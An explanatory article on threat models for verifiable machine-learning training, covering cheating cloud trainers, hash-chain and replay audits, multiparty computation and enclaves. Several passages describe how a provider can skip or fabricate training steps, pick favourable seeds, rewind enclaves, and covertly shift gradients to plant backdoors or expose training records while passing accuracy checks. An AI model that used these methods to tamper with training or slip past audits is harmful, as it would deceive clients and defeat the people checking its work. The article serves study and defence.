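# Threat models for verifiable machine learning: curious hosts, cheating trainers and auditors who check a sample

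## How to specify an adversary against model training

Verifiable machine learning is the study of how one party can check that another trained or ran a machine-learning model as promised. It draws on cryptography, computer security and a much older worry about handing work to someone else's computer. For training, the customer is usually a company that has data but not enough hardware. It pays a cloud service to fine-tune a large language model, which means training an existing model further on the company's data. The company later receives the fine-tuned model, or just the right to query it.

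*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider can cheat a client who pays for three epochs (full passes) over 100,000 samples. The provider runs one epoch on 50,000 samples and bills for the whole job, having done a sixth of the work by processing 50,000 samples instead of 300,000. The model may still pass rough checks, with the weakness showing up only on unusual inputs.

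A good benchmark score does not show that the provider trained the model as instructed, because many different training runs produce models that answer the benchmark's questions about equally well. The base model was probably decent already, and the first pass over the data may have brought most of the improvement. Testing is even less likely to reveal a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger will almost certainly never type it. A bad score does not prove cheating either, since an honest provider can follow its instructions and get a poor model from poor data. So the client needs evidence about the training itself.

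### A run as a chain of states

Training proceeds in steps. At each one the software takes a small batch of examples, works out how each weight (each adjustable number in the model) should change to reduce the error on that batch, and changes it slightly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, write $S_i$ for the training state after step $i$ and $x_i$ for the batch, so that one step is a transition

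$$(S_{i-1}, x_i) \rightarrow S_i$$

and a run of $N$ steps is a chain from $S_0$, which contains the base model, to $S_N$, which contains the finished one.

The state includes the weights, the running averages that the optimizer (the rule for updating weights) keeps from earlier steps, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the current position in the data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state. Replay means loading a checkpoint, running some of the following steps again and comparing the result with the trainer's record. A checkpoint that holds only weights is a poor starting point for replay, because two runs with identical weights after step 5 but different optimizer averages will have different weights after step 6.

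In this notation, "we trained your model as agreed" becomes four statements that an outsider can examine separately: $S_0$ contains the agreed base model, each $x_i$ is the batch that the agreed data and order call for, each arrow follows the agreed rule, and $S_N$ contains the model that the client received. Nearly every cheat makes at least one of these statements false. The exception is running several honest chains and showing only one.

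Four roles recur in these threat models. The trainer, also called the prover, provider or server, runs the training and must convince others that it did so correctly. The host controls the machines on which training runs. The client orders the training and supplies data or a specification, and the auditor, or verifier, checks the work. One organisation often plays two roles. Jin and colleagues' provider is both trainer and host, and their client is also the auditor. *OVIG* (2026) has a model owner, an untrusted provider and an audit committee with an odd number of members, presumably to prevent tied votes.

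### The questions a threat model must answer

A threat model lists the assumptions under which a check's designers say it works. It must specify who may misbehave, what they want, what they control and know, how much they can compute, which components everyone trusts, and which attacks are out of scope.

In Jin and colleagues' threat model, the adversary is a cloud provider, either dishonest itself or under an intruder's control, that wants to manipulate training without detection. It knows exactly how the checking works and controls everything outside the enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. The client trusts the enclave, the hash functions and the base-model fingerprint that the provider publishes before any contract exists. The threat model excludes attacks on enclaves and hash functions.

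A threat model needs to limit the adversary's computing power, because an adversary with unlimited power could break the hashes by brute-force search. Xia and colleagues let the provider control execution from end to end but assume it cannot break the hashes or predict the random numbers that the auditor draws once the records are final. They also assume that the provider and auditor do not collude and that nothing leaks through side channels such as timing.

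Small phrases in these statements can change which adversaries a guarantee covers. *Training Witnesses* (2026) gives the trainer "user-level" control of the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage, and lets it collude with the program that produces the evidence. The system relies on an obfuscated virtual machine, running alongside the training, to measure the rest of the system. A host that owns the operating system and the hardware has more than user-level control, so a client worried about the host should not assume that the guarantee holds against it.

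An adversary specification also depends on what the trainer promised. A client who orders routine fine-tuning can fix the data, the settings and the number of steps beforehand. A research team usually cannot, because it finds out which architecture and settings work by trying them. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore uses a partial commitment, in which the workflow fixes the dataset and the performance that the model must reach, and the scientist commits to one candidate procedure after exploring. An auditor can then hold the scientist to that procedure, but the commitment does not cover the discarded attempts.

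### Four kinds of adversary

Cryptographers classify adversaries by how far they will depart from the protocol, the agreed sequence of computations and messages. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) and *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023) give the same three types. Work on paid training needs a fourth.

An *honest but curious* adversary, also called semi-honest or passive, follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. For example, a cloud might train a hospital's diagnostic model as ordered but copy the patient records from memory. Sharma and Chen (2020) report in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* that most methods for training on confidential data assume this kind of cloud, and often also assume that two servers will not combine the information they hold. Those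 methods keep the records secret but assume the training is done correctly, so they don't protect a client who pays for three epochs and gets one.

A *malicious* adversary may depart from the protocol in any way its computing power allows. Jin and colleagues give the example of an employee at the provider who adds a backdoor to the training set and removes it after training, so anyone who later inspects the data finds it clean.

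A *covert* adversary will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low enough. Bontekoe and colleagues describe it as able to do everything a malicious adversary can, but require honest parties only to detect cheating with a given probability, on the assumption that a fine or a damaged reputation will deter it. A big cloud company might skip a tenth of the training steps if nobody audited, but train in full once it knew that a few customers did. Some protocols also let the party who catches a cheat produce a certificate that convinces outsiders, which makes the threat to reputation more believable.

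A *rational* adversary cheats only when the expected payoff exceeds that of honest work. The provider that ran one epoch instead of three fits this description, since it wanted to reduce its computing bill and a large enough deposit could deter it. The rational type is similar to the covert type, and differs mostly in requiring estimates of the savings from cheating, the chance of detection and the penalty. Treating a saboteur as rational in this narrow sense would be a mistake, because the employee with the backdoor does not care about the computing bill, and the employer would forfeit the deposit.

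Each of these labels applies to one party, so a system can combine several. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) assumes a malicious trainer and a semi-honest auditor, who runs the check properly and reports the verdict truthfully but may try to reconstruct the weights or the private training text from whatever the trainer sends.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Once the adversary is specified, three properties determine how good a check is. The trainer, as prover, delivers a result with some evidence, and the auditor accepts or rejects the result.

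*Completeness* means that the auditor accepts an honest trainer's work always, or with at least some stated probability $c$. *Soundness* means that the auditor accepts a false claim with probability at most $s$, whatever a dishonest trainer does. In the classical definition that Woodcock and colleagues give, $c$ is 2/3 and $s$ is 1/3. These bounds are loose, but repeating the check tightens them. If a false claim passes one check half the time, it passes $\sigma$ independent checks with probability $2^{-\sigma}$, or about one in a thousand for ten checks.

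A proof, in the strict sense, is sound even against a cheating trainer with unlimited computing power. An argument is sound only against one with realistic computing power, and schemes for checking training that depend on hashes offer at most this weaker guarantee. *Knowledge soundness* is a variant that *ZKBoost* (2026) defines for XGBoost, a widely used method built on decision trees. It requires a trainer who passes the check to know a dataset and a model that the declared algorithm derives from it. The definition requires knowledge because such a dataset might exist without the trainer possessing it.

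*Zero knowledge* protects the trainer by ensuring that the auditor learns only that the claim is true. The formal test is whether somebody without the secret could have generated a convincing imitation of everything the auditor saw. If so, the auditor cannot have learned the secret from it. The definition in ZKBoost covers malicious auditors, while zkLLMPoT requires protection only against semi-honest ones. Many systems do not provide zero knowledge. Xia and colleagues, for example, let their auditor open the model, the checkpoints and the batches.

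All three properties are relative to a claim. *zkLLMPoT* has "proof of training" in its title, but the claim it covers is that a committed set of weights reaches a certain loss on text that the auditor chooses, and it does not cover the steps that produced the weights. A trainer who ignored the agreed procedure but still ended up with good weights would pass without violating soundness, because the claim about the loss is true.

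### The ways to cheat

Xia and colleagues sort a malicious trainer's options into seven families, A1 to A7. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) lists six, also numbered from A1, for a system in which the trainer supplies a cryptographic proof for every step. The two numberings do not correspond, so the table matches the lists by content.

| Cheat | What the trainer does | Xia and colleagues | Akgül and colleagues |
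|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Leaves out steps, batches or precision | A1 step skipping; A2 smaller batches | A3 skipped or duplicated steps; A5 arithmetic cruder than the agreed error limit |
| Cheaper substitute | Starts from a weaker base model | A2 cheaper base model | No separate family |
| Fabrication | Submits records that no real computation produced | A3 artifact forgery | No separate family |
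| Tampering with a step | Alters gradients or optimizer values | A4 transition tampering | A4 modified optimizer states |
| Undeclared data or settings | Uses other examples or another learning rate | A6 specification falsification | A1 examples outside the policy; A2 altered hyperparameters |
| Manipulated randomness | Picks random choices to suit itself | A5 randomness manipulation | No separate family |
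| Rewritten records | Changes the history afterwards | A7 seal-integrity violation | A6 tampering with the manifest of data and settings |

The gaps in the last column come partly from the design. Akgül and colleagues' auditor demands an unbroken series of proofs from the published fingerprint of the base model to the fingerprint of the final one, so a trainer cannot insert a substitute base model or an invented state. They also name a defence for each of their own families. For instance, membership proofs and quotas keep out undeclared examples, and a public notary that records the fingerprints of the data, base model and settings before training makes later tampering with the manifest visible.

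A list like this records the threats its designers considered, not test results. Xia and colleagues say they did not demonstrate all seven families in live runs on language models. They also put one serious danger out of scope. A trainer who declares harmful data at the outset and then trains on exactly that data will pass every check of the computation.

### Skipping, fabrication and rewinding in a ten-step run

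For example, a trainer runs ten steps, from $S_0$ to $S_{10}$, saves checkpoints after steps 5 and 10, and records a fingerprint of every state.

Suppose the trainer skips the update at step 7, records an $S_7$ with the same weights as $S_6$, and then carries out steps 8, 9 and 10 correctly. An auditor who tests only step 8, starting from the recorded $S_7$, gets the recorded $S_8$ and finds nothing wrong. As Xia and colleagues point out, a corrupted state passes down the chain, and every later step is a correct computation on a bad input. The auditor would catch the skip by replaying from the checkpoint at step 5, because that replay includes step 7. Xia and colleagues skipped the update at step 51 of a 100-step run on a model with seven billion parameters. The recorded size of the update was zero, while a replay of that step gave 0.0618.

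Now suppose the trainer *fabricates* the run. It obtains a plausible $S_{10}$ with less computation, invents $S_1$ to $S_9$ by interpolating in equal steps between the base model's weights and the final weights, and makes up a smooth loss curve to match. Almost every transition is now false, whereas the skipping trainer falsified only one. Replaying any single transition should therefore expose the fabrication, unless the auditor's tolerance is loose enough to accept the invented states.

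*Rewinding* means returning to an earlier state, and the literature uses it, along with rollback and forking, for at least three different acts.

- A host restores an old state. After step 8 the host quietly puts back the saved state from step 5, and the training program, which has no memory of steps 6 to 8 except what is in that state, runs them again. The host can feed it different batches the second time and keep both versions. The trainer may be entirely honest and is then the victim. Enclaves are exposed to this as well if the host controls their storage.
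- A trainer branches and shows the best branch. From $S_6$ it runs steps 7 to 10 five times with five random seeds, and submits the branch that scores highest. All ten transitions in the submitted chain are genuine, so a full replay passes. The client who wanted a fair account of what the procedure yields on a single attempt has still been misled, and the only cure is to fix the seed, or the rule for choosing it, before the run.
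- A trainer rewrites its log afterwards. It trains on a poisoned batch at step 7 and later replaces the entry for $x_7$ with a clean batch, as the employee with the backdoor did. Nobody goes back to an earlier training state here. A replay of step 7 from the clean batch would not produce the recorded $S_7$, and if the trainer had already published a fingerprint of the log, the edit would not match that either.

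### What hashes fix, and what they leave open

The fingerprints in all these schemes are hashes. A hash function turns data of any size, even a multi-gigabyte checkpoint, into a short value, typically 256 bits. The useful ones are collision-resistant, meaning that no realistic amount of computing will find two different inputs with the same hash. A trainer who hands over the hash of a checkpoint has made a *commitment*. The trainer can reveal the checkpoint later, and anyone can hash it and compare, but the trainer cannot substitute a different one. If the contents might be guessable, the trainer mixes in a secret random value, called a salt, before hashing so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing it.

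A *hash chain* commits to a sequence. Each new value takes in the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is the record of step $i$ and $\|$ means placing one after the other. Akgül and colleagues put into each link a hash of the weight update, the learning rate and an identifier for the batch. In the ten-step run, changing $r_7$ changes $h_7$, and with it $h_8$, $h_9$ and $h_{10}$. An auditor who holds only $h_{10}$ will notice any edit, deletion or reordering in the whole log once the trainer opens it.

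A *Merkle tree* lets the trainer commit to a large collection and later open one item without opening the rest. The trainer hashes each item, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. To show that an item belongs, the trainer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. This takes three supplied hashes for eight items and 18 for the 200,000 instruction-and-response pairs in one of Akgül and colleagues' training mixtures. Their tree covers each example's source, licence and preprocessing as well as its text, so a later change to the licence would show up just as a change to the text would.

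All of this fixes only what the trainer claimed. The nine invented states of the fabricated run are no harder to hash than real ones, and they form a valid chain. As Xia and colleagues write, "a valid hash alone does not certify execution". A chain also doesn't show that it is the only one, so a trainer with five branches can build five chains and publish the one it prefers. A trainer who can prepare several sealed records and pick among them after seeing the auditor's random numbers can evade the audit. To prevent this, these protocols have the trainer commit to one record and someone else note the time before the auditor chooses which steps to replay.

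Jin and colleagues raise the objection that, in outsourced training, the untrusted provider computes the hashes, whereas a company that stores files in the cloud hashes them itself before uploading and so has good reason to trust the hashes. They reply that the provider cannot adjust the ends of the chain, which are the client's own data and the base model, whose hash the provider published before it knew the client. Replay then connects the recorded states to those ends, piece by piece. The reply seems right for the replayed pieces. Jin and colleagues concede that any damage done in a piece that nobody replays stands, although the hashes still prevent the trainer from altering the record of it.

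The contents of the record also matter. When Xia and colleagues left the specification's fingerprint out of the record, a trainer could swap the base model undetected. Without the batch, the trainer could use undeclared data. When the record did not bind the checkpoint, the trainer could forge the last checkpoint.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

Replay is complicated because the same computation often gives different numbers on computers. Computers store most non-integers in floating point, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00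 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. The answers differ even though nobody cheated. Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. In standard 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 from left to right, and to 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

Training consists largely of long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) add in thousands of parallel pieces. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how software libraries choose among many ways of splitting a sum, depending on the chip and the shape of the data. *Hawkeye* (2026) attributes some of the variation in results to Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units in NVIDIA's chips, which accumulate and round at different points from an ordinary processor. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA's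 documentation for its cuDNN library states that no routine guarantees identical bits across architectures. In training, a tiny discrepancy in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible, in their sense, if it gives the same bits on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most training software provides only the first. To get the second, they had to fix one order of addition everywhere, make every chip treat numbers very close to zero the same way, and replace the random-number generators, because each maker's generator produces different numbers from the same seed. This worked, but standard software without these constraints processed about five times as many tokens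 (pieces of text) per second on six machines.

Auditing is easier when the auditor has the same hardware and software as the trainer. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit. The deterministic settings they used slowed training by 13 to 77 percent, depending on the model and text length.

An auditor who replays training has to choose a *tolerance*, the largest difference between record and replay that the auditor will accept. This choice trades completeness against soundness. If the tolerance is zero and the hardware differs, honest trainers fail. Jin and colleagues accept a replayed value when its relative difference from the record is below a set threshold. Xia and colleagues require identical bits, arguing that any accepted margin lets a trainer push the model slightly in a chosen direction at every step, within the limit, until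 the small shifts add up.

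## Joint training on secret data when the servers are assumed honest but curious

Suppose several hospitals want to train one model on all their patients' records, but privacy law stops them from showing the records to each other or to a cloud company. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that lets them train the model without doing so. Each hospital splits every number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends each piece to a different server. The servers train the model by exchanging messages about their shares. No server sees a record, gradient or weight during training, and the protocol reveals only the agreed output.

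Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, trained a small neural network this way to recognise cytomegalovirus infection from measurements of single cells. Two servers held the shares and a third helped them multiply. Over ten splits of the data, the network classified 72.7 percent of its inputs correctly, against 72.1 percent for the version trained on unprotected data. The difference means little, because each split had only six test donors. Training for twenty passes over the data took about 20 minutes, or 45 minutes when the researchers slowed the connection between servers from 5 to 1 gigabit per second, so communication accounts for much of MPC's running time.

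Those records stay private only if the servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares. Magara and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their system.

### Computing on shares

In this example, arithmetic wraps around at 100, so only the last two digits count. Magara and colleagues' system wraps around at $2^{64}$. A hospital with the secret number 7 picks a random number, 82, and sends it to server A. It sends 25 to server B, because 82 + 25 = 107, which wraps to 7. Server A learns nothing about the secret from 82, since the secret could still be anything from 0 to 99, depending on what B holds. A second hospital splits its secret 9 into 61 for A and 48 for B.

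The servers can add without communicating. A adds its two shares and gets 43, and B adds its two and gets 73. Together these make 116, which wraps to 16, the sum of 7 and 9.

Multiplication is harder, because A cannot multiply its share by one that only B holds. The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*: two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, which a helper or an earlier protocol has already split between the servers. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the servers reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$ to each other. These differences look random to anyone who doesn't know $a$ and $b$. The servers then compute shares of the product from

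$$xy = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e$$

where they know $d$ and $e$ openly and hold $a$, $b$ and $c$ as shares. With $a = 83$ and $b = 46$, the wrapped values are $c = 18$, $d = 24$ and $e = 63$. The servers might end up with 96 and 67 as their shares of the product, and 96 + 67 = 163 wraps to 63, which is 7 × 9.

Training consists mostly of additions and multiplications, but some steps, such as divisions and square roots, are slow to compute on shares. Magara and colleagues therefore used a simpler optimizer in place of Adam, their network's usual one, which needs a division and a square root for every weight.

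### What passive security covers, and why people settle for it

Cryptographers call a protocol *passively secure* if it protects the inputs against honest-but-curious servers, up to some maximum number of them working together. This threat model assumes that the servers follow the protocol, so integrity holds only "by assumption", as De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) put it in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of multi-party computation (MPC) protocols. Passive security also doesn't limit what the finished model reveals about its training data, because it doesn't protect against leaks through the output.

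The main reason for assuming that servers are honest but curious is to reduce overhead. *LRD-MPC* (2026), a system for running models on shares, concentrates on passive protocols for this reason, and *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the passive assumption as usual in work on secure inference.

The other reason to assume that servers are honest is reputation. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), Jin, Rachuri and colleagues at Visa Research design joint training for companies that hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank and a credit card company. Three servers run by separate organisations do the shared part of the work. The team assumes these organisations will not deviate from the protocol, because the legal and reputational damage would outweigh the gain.

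This argument is really about covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, so it holds only if there is some chance that somebody will notice. A passive protocol has no step for detecting cheating. The participants can test the finished model, so the argument depends a good deal on whether cheating would lower the model's accuracy. An operator's reputation would also do little to deter a lone saboteur on its staff, like the employee with the backdoor.

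### Adding an error to a number nobody can see

In the multiplication above, server A held 96 and B held 67. Suppose A adds 5 to its share, which wraps around from 101 to 1. The two shares then combine to 68 instead of 63. A has changed the result by an amount it chose, without learning the product.

Many three-server schemes give each share of the secret data to two servers, so a mismatch exposes a server that changes a stored share. This redundancy does not protect multiplication, during which the servers create and exchange new shares. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries*, explain that a cheating server can introduce an error during multiplication and leave the shares consistent. They also cite a proof that in typical schemes of this type the cheating server can only add an error to the output.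 The server has to choose that error without seeing any of the data.

Jagielski and co-authors (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, worked out what a server could do with it during training. (Rachuri, of the Visa team, is one of the co-authors, and the group had raised the problem earlier in a workshop paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC*.) Their simplest case is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label by weighting the features of an example and squashing the total into a number between 0 and 1. The gradient, meaning the change that training calls for, is for weight $i$

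$$g_i = F \times X_i, \qquad F = \text{prediction} - \text{label}$$

where $X_i$ is the $i$-th feature. The servers compute $g_i$ by multiplying two secrets, so a cheating server can add any number $v_i$ it likes to the result. Doing this for every weight moves the whole gradient by a chosen vector, which Jagielski and colleagues call *gradient shifting*.

In *gradient scaling*, the server tampers with the prediction instead. If it forces the prediction to 100, $F$ is 100 when the secret label is 0 and 99 when it is 1. Either way, the example pushes the model towards "no" about a hundred times harder than any honest example could. The server can choose the direction and size of the push, but it cannot exaggerate or reverse the correct update, because it doesn't know the label.

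*Gradient zeroing* removes an example from training. Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A large negative error can make every ReLU output zero, and then nearly the whole gradient for that example is zero. Logistic regression has no such units, and Jagielski and colleagues know of no way to zero its gradients.

### What the attacks achieved

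To plant a backdoor by shifting, the attacker must work out which vector to add without seeing the model. For logistic regression, Jagielski and colleagues had the attacker train a similar model on its own data, compute the gradient a poisoned example would produce there, and add that gradient to the secret training. This does not work for neural networks, because two networks trained for the same task can have completely different weights. The attacker instead overwrites one neuron so that it responds only to the trigger, and connects it strongly to the wrong answer.

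In every dataset, the backdoor was meant to make the model misclassify class 0 examples as class 1 whenever the first feature equalled 1. The results below are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | Logistic regression | 84% | 83% | 99.96% |
| Texas (hospital stays) | Logistic regression | 61% | 61% | 100% |
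| Purchase (shopping records) | Logistic regression | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two-layer network | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Texas | Two-layer network | 58% | 57% | 100% |
| Purchase | Two-layer network | 55% | 51% | 100% |

Without the attack, the trigger produced the wrong answer at most 1 percent of the time.

The attacks on privacy are perhaps more surprising, since the protocol was meant to protect privacy. Membership inference means working out from a finished model whether a particular record was in its training data. Mislabelled records are easier to detect because they leave a stronger trace, and scaling can make the model treat any record as if it were mislabelled. With scaling, the attacker identified 76 percent of the training records for the Texas logistic regression, up from 3 percent without it, while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. For the Texas network,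 the figure rose from 0.8 to 46.6 percent. Gains were smaller elsewhere, and attacks on the Fashion-MNIST models identified only 2 to 5 percent of members. An attacker who doesn't know the order of the training data cannot choose whose record to expose.

A cruder attack recovers a whole record. The attacker scales up one example in the last batch by a factor of 10,000, so that its gradient dominates the weights and makes them, in effect, an enlarged copy of the example. Jagielski and colleagues used this attack to recover clothing images from a logistic regression model with an average error of 1.7 percent of the pixel range. The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 10 percent, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

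Another experiment simulated five US states pooling census records, with an attacker who wanted the joint model to perform badly for California. Scaling cut a network's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points for California and 2.7 points for the other states.

### How far the result reaches

Jagielski and colleagues ran these experiments in a simulator rather than an actual MPC protocol, which let them work on one graphics processor. The simulator trains on plaintext, uses the approximations that MPC requires, and injects errors of the kind a cheating server could add. It provides good evidence about whether a model that receives such errors picks up the backdoor, but weaker evidence about whether a given MPC program would run normally with the errors in it. For instance, the simulator used real numbers, while MPC software stores fractions in a fixed number of digits, which a huge error might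 overflow.

The backdoor results weaken the case for relying on accuracy checks. In five of the six backdoor experiments, accuracy fell by a point or less. Even the four-point fall on the Purchase network might pass unnoticed, because participants who train only once, on data they cannot see together, have no honest run to compare with. Some of the attacks do show up in tests. Anyone who tests the model will notice an accuracy of 10 percent, but by then the attacker already has the record. A test broken down by state could show that the model did badly on California, but California's records might simply be harder to predict.

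The attacks depend on a server being able to add a known error to a product, which is typical of protocols built on secret sharing. They do not show that every passive protocol has this weakness. Garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a circuit of logic gates for another to evaluate, would need a separate analysis. Their basic version also assumes honest behaviour, so there is no reason to expect it to guarantee a correct model. Jagielski and colleagues attacked only models that are tiny by current standards, and they did not attack the fine-tuning of a language model. Fine-tuning might be easier to attack in one respect, because an attacker who has the public base model knows roughly what the secret weights are.

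The attacks also did not break any cryptography. The shares stayed secret throughout, and passive security never covered a server that deviates from the protocol. The flaw is the informal assumption that servers will not cheat because cheating would embarrass them.

### Active security and its price

The obvious response is to use protocols that also withstand malicious servers, which cryptographers call *actively secure*. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2020) had already done this in *VerifyTL*. They rejected the honest-but-curious assumption as unrealistic for organisations that share what their models have learned, and used SPDZ, a protocol that attaches a tag to every secret value.

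The tag is the value multiplied by a secret key $\alpha$, and the servers hold both the tag and the key only as shares. Suppose $\alpha$ is 17. The tag for 63 is then 71, because 17 × 63 = 1,071, which reduces to 71 in modular arithmetic. A server that adds 5 to the value must also add 17 × 5 = 85 to the tag, and since it doesn't know $\alpha$, it has to guess that amount. The servers check the tags before they accept a result.

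In the toy example, a server that adds 50 instead of 5 must change the tag by 50 when $\alpha$ is odd and by nothing when $\alpha$ is even, so a guess succeeds half the time. Computers have the same problem because their arithmetic wraps around at powers of two. De Viti and colleagues describe how to fix this by making every value and the key $s$ bits longer, which reduces the chance of cheating successfully to $2^{-s}$. The servers must also check the Beaver triples by opening a random selection of them, because a triple with a wrong $c$ would corrupt the product before the tags could catch the error.

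Lu and colleagues instead run the cheap passive protocol first and check all the multiplications together before anyone sees the result. If each multiplication claims that $x_i y_i = z_i$, the servers test whether

$$\sum_i r^i \, \alpha \,(x_i y_i - z_i) = 0$$

for a random $r$, picked after the multiplications, and a secret random $\alpha$. The powers of $r$ stop a cheat from hiding an error of +5 in one product behind an error of −5 in another. The factor $\alpha$ stops it from cancelling the total during the check itself.

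The overhead of active security depends on how many servers might be corrupt. With three servers and at most one corrupt, it can be modest. Lu and colleagues say that earlier actively secure multiplications took at least twice as long as passive ones, but report that their own check took far less time than the computation it checked. They built and measured the check for running models, not for training them. De Viti and colleagues found a case where an actively secure three-server protocol compared lists of numbers faster than a passive garbled circuit, because the network was slow and the garbled circuit sends much more data.

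Active security, which protects the data even if a server deviates from the protocol, takes much more time and traffic than passive security, which assumes both servers follow it. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), moving from passive to active security raised the running time of the same calculation on a small image classifier from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. A passive protocol designed for the task needed only 4.3 seconds, so the general-purpose active protocol took more than a hundred times as long. Training takes even more computation, and *SecDVA* (2026), which presents a system for pricing datasets, describes complete training under actively secure two-party computation as impractical in realistic applications.

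Putting less of the training into MPC helps. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) has cars train on their own images and uses MPC only to average their models. The passively secure version finished in about 30 seconds, and the cars could do the extra preparation for active security while parked. But with this design, a client cannot check the training inside each car.

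Active security also has gaps. A hospital can still submit poisoned records, and the servers will faithfully compute on them. Most of these protocols stop when a check fails, so a saboteur can prevent the training from ever finishing, and their reputation won't suffer unless the protocol also identifies them. The checks give assurance only to the servers that took part, so an outside client who trusts none of them needs public verifiability, as Bontekoe and colleagues call it, which requires additional tools such as zero-knowledge proofs.

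### Where the passive assumption is still reasonable

The honest-but-curious assumption fits threats in which someone reads data without changing what the servers do. If a thief copies one server's disks, or a court orders one operator to hand over its files, the shares obtained are useless without those on the other servers. The same is true for an employee who can read a server's memory but cannot change its software. Hospitals that would otherwise have pooled their records in one database gain a lot from this protection, even if it doesn't let them verify anything about the model.

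The assumption also makes sense when the participants have separate grounds for believing that the servers run the right code, for example because each server runs inside an enclave. It is useful for a first version of a system too. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues built theirs from standard operations such as multiplication and comparison, so they expect that actively secure versions could replace the passively secure ones without a new design, with whatever overhead the stronger versions add.

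## Training inside an enclave on a host that can rewind it

An enclave keeps data secret from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts part of the memory and stops all other software, even the operating system, from reading or changing it. The training program inside the enclave works on ordinary numbers instead of shares, so it runs much faster than multiparty computation. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) trained one decision tree inside an enclave in under six seconds. They cite multiparty protocols that take 29 to 865 seconds per tree.

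Intel's SGX protects a single application. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a customer can move existing software in without rewriting it. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) describes a joint training system that uses virtual-machine enclaves to keep the datasets, the model and the training code confidential. Other designs put less inside the enclave; the auditing system AFTUNE, for example, uses enclaves only for checking.

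### What attestation establishes

*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) explains how a remote client can use remote attestation to check which program an enclave is running. A trusted component of the machine hashes the enclave's code together with facts about the machine, such as its security patches, and signs the hash with a private key. The client checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the client sends its data over an encrypted connection.

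Besides secrecy, attestation gives the client assurance that the provider cannot replace a program that runs three epochs with one that runs only one. Passive multiparty computation would not prevent that substitution. But attestation covers only the identity of the code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that it does not show the code is correct. A training script with a backdoor still gets a valid signature, so somebody has to read the script.

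### What the host still controls

The host controls everything around the enclave, including the disk, and can time everything the enclave does. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017), the host can also start, stop and restart the enclave at any time, run several copies at once, and delay, drop or replay any message.

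An enclave's memory is lost when the enclave stops, so a training job that might crash has to save its state to disk. It protects the state by *sealing* it, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from its own master key and the enclave's identity. Only the same program on the same machine can open the sealed file, and the program can detect whether anyone has altered it. But the program can't check the file's age, so a file sealed last week opens just as well as one sealed a minute ago.

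Suppose the enclave starts in state $S_0$ and seals it, then trains on batch $x_1$, reaches $S_1$ and seals that too. The host kills the enclave and restarts it. When the program requests its saved state, the host supplies the file with $S_0$. The file decrypts correctly, and the program, which has no record of $x_1$, trains on the next batch $x_2$ from $S_0$. This *rollback* leaves the enclave in a state that no honest run contains, because in an honest run $x_2$ would have followed $x_1$.

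For a *fork*, the host needs no old file. It launches a second copy of the program on the same machine and gives both copies $S_0$. One copy trains on $x_1$ and the other on $x_2$. Wilde and colleagues note that the hardware cannot distinguish two copies of one program on one machine, so both pass attestation and the host can choose which one answers the client. Even a program that saves nothing is vulnerable if it uses random numbers. The host can run many copies and keep the result it likes best, as the trainer with five seeds did, but here every result comes with a valid attestation.

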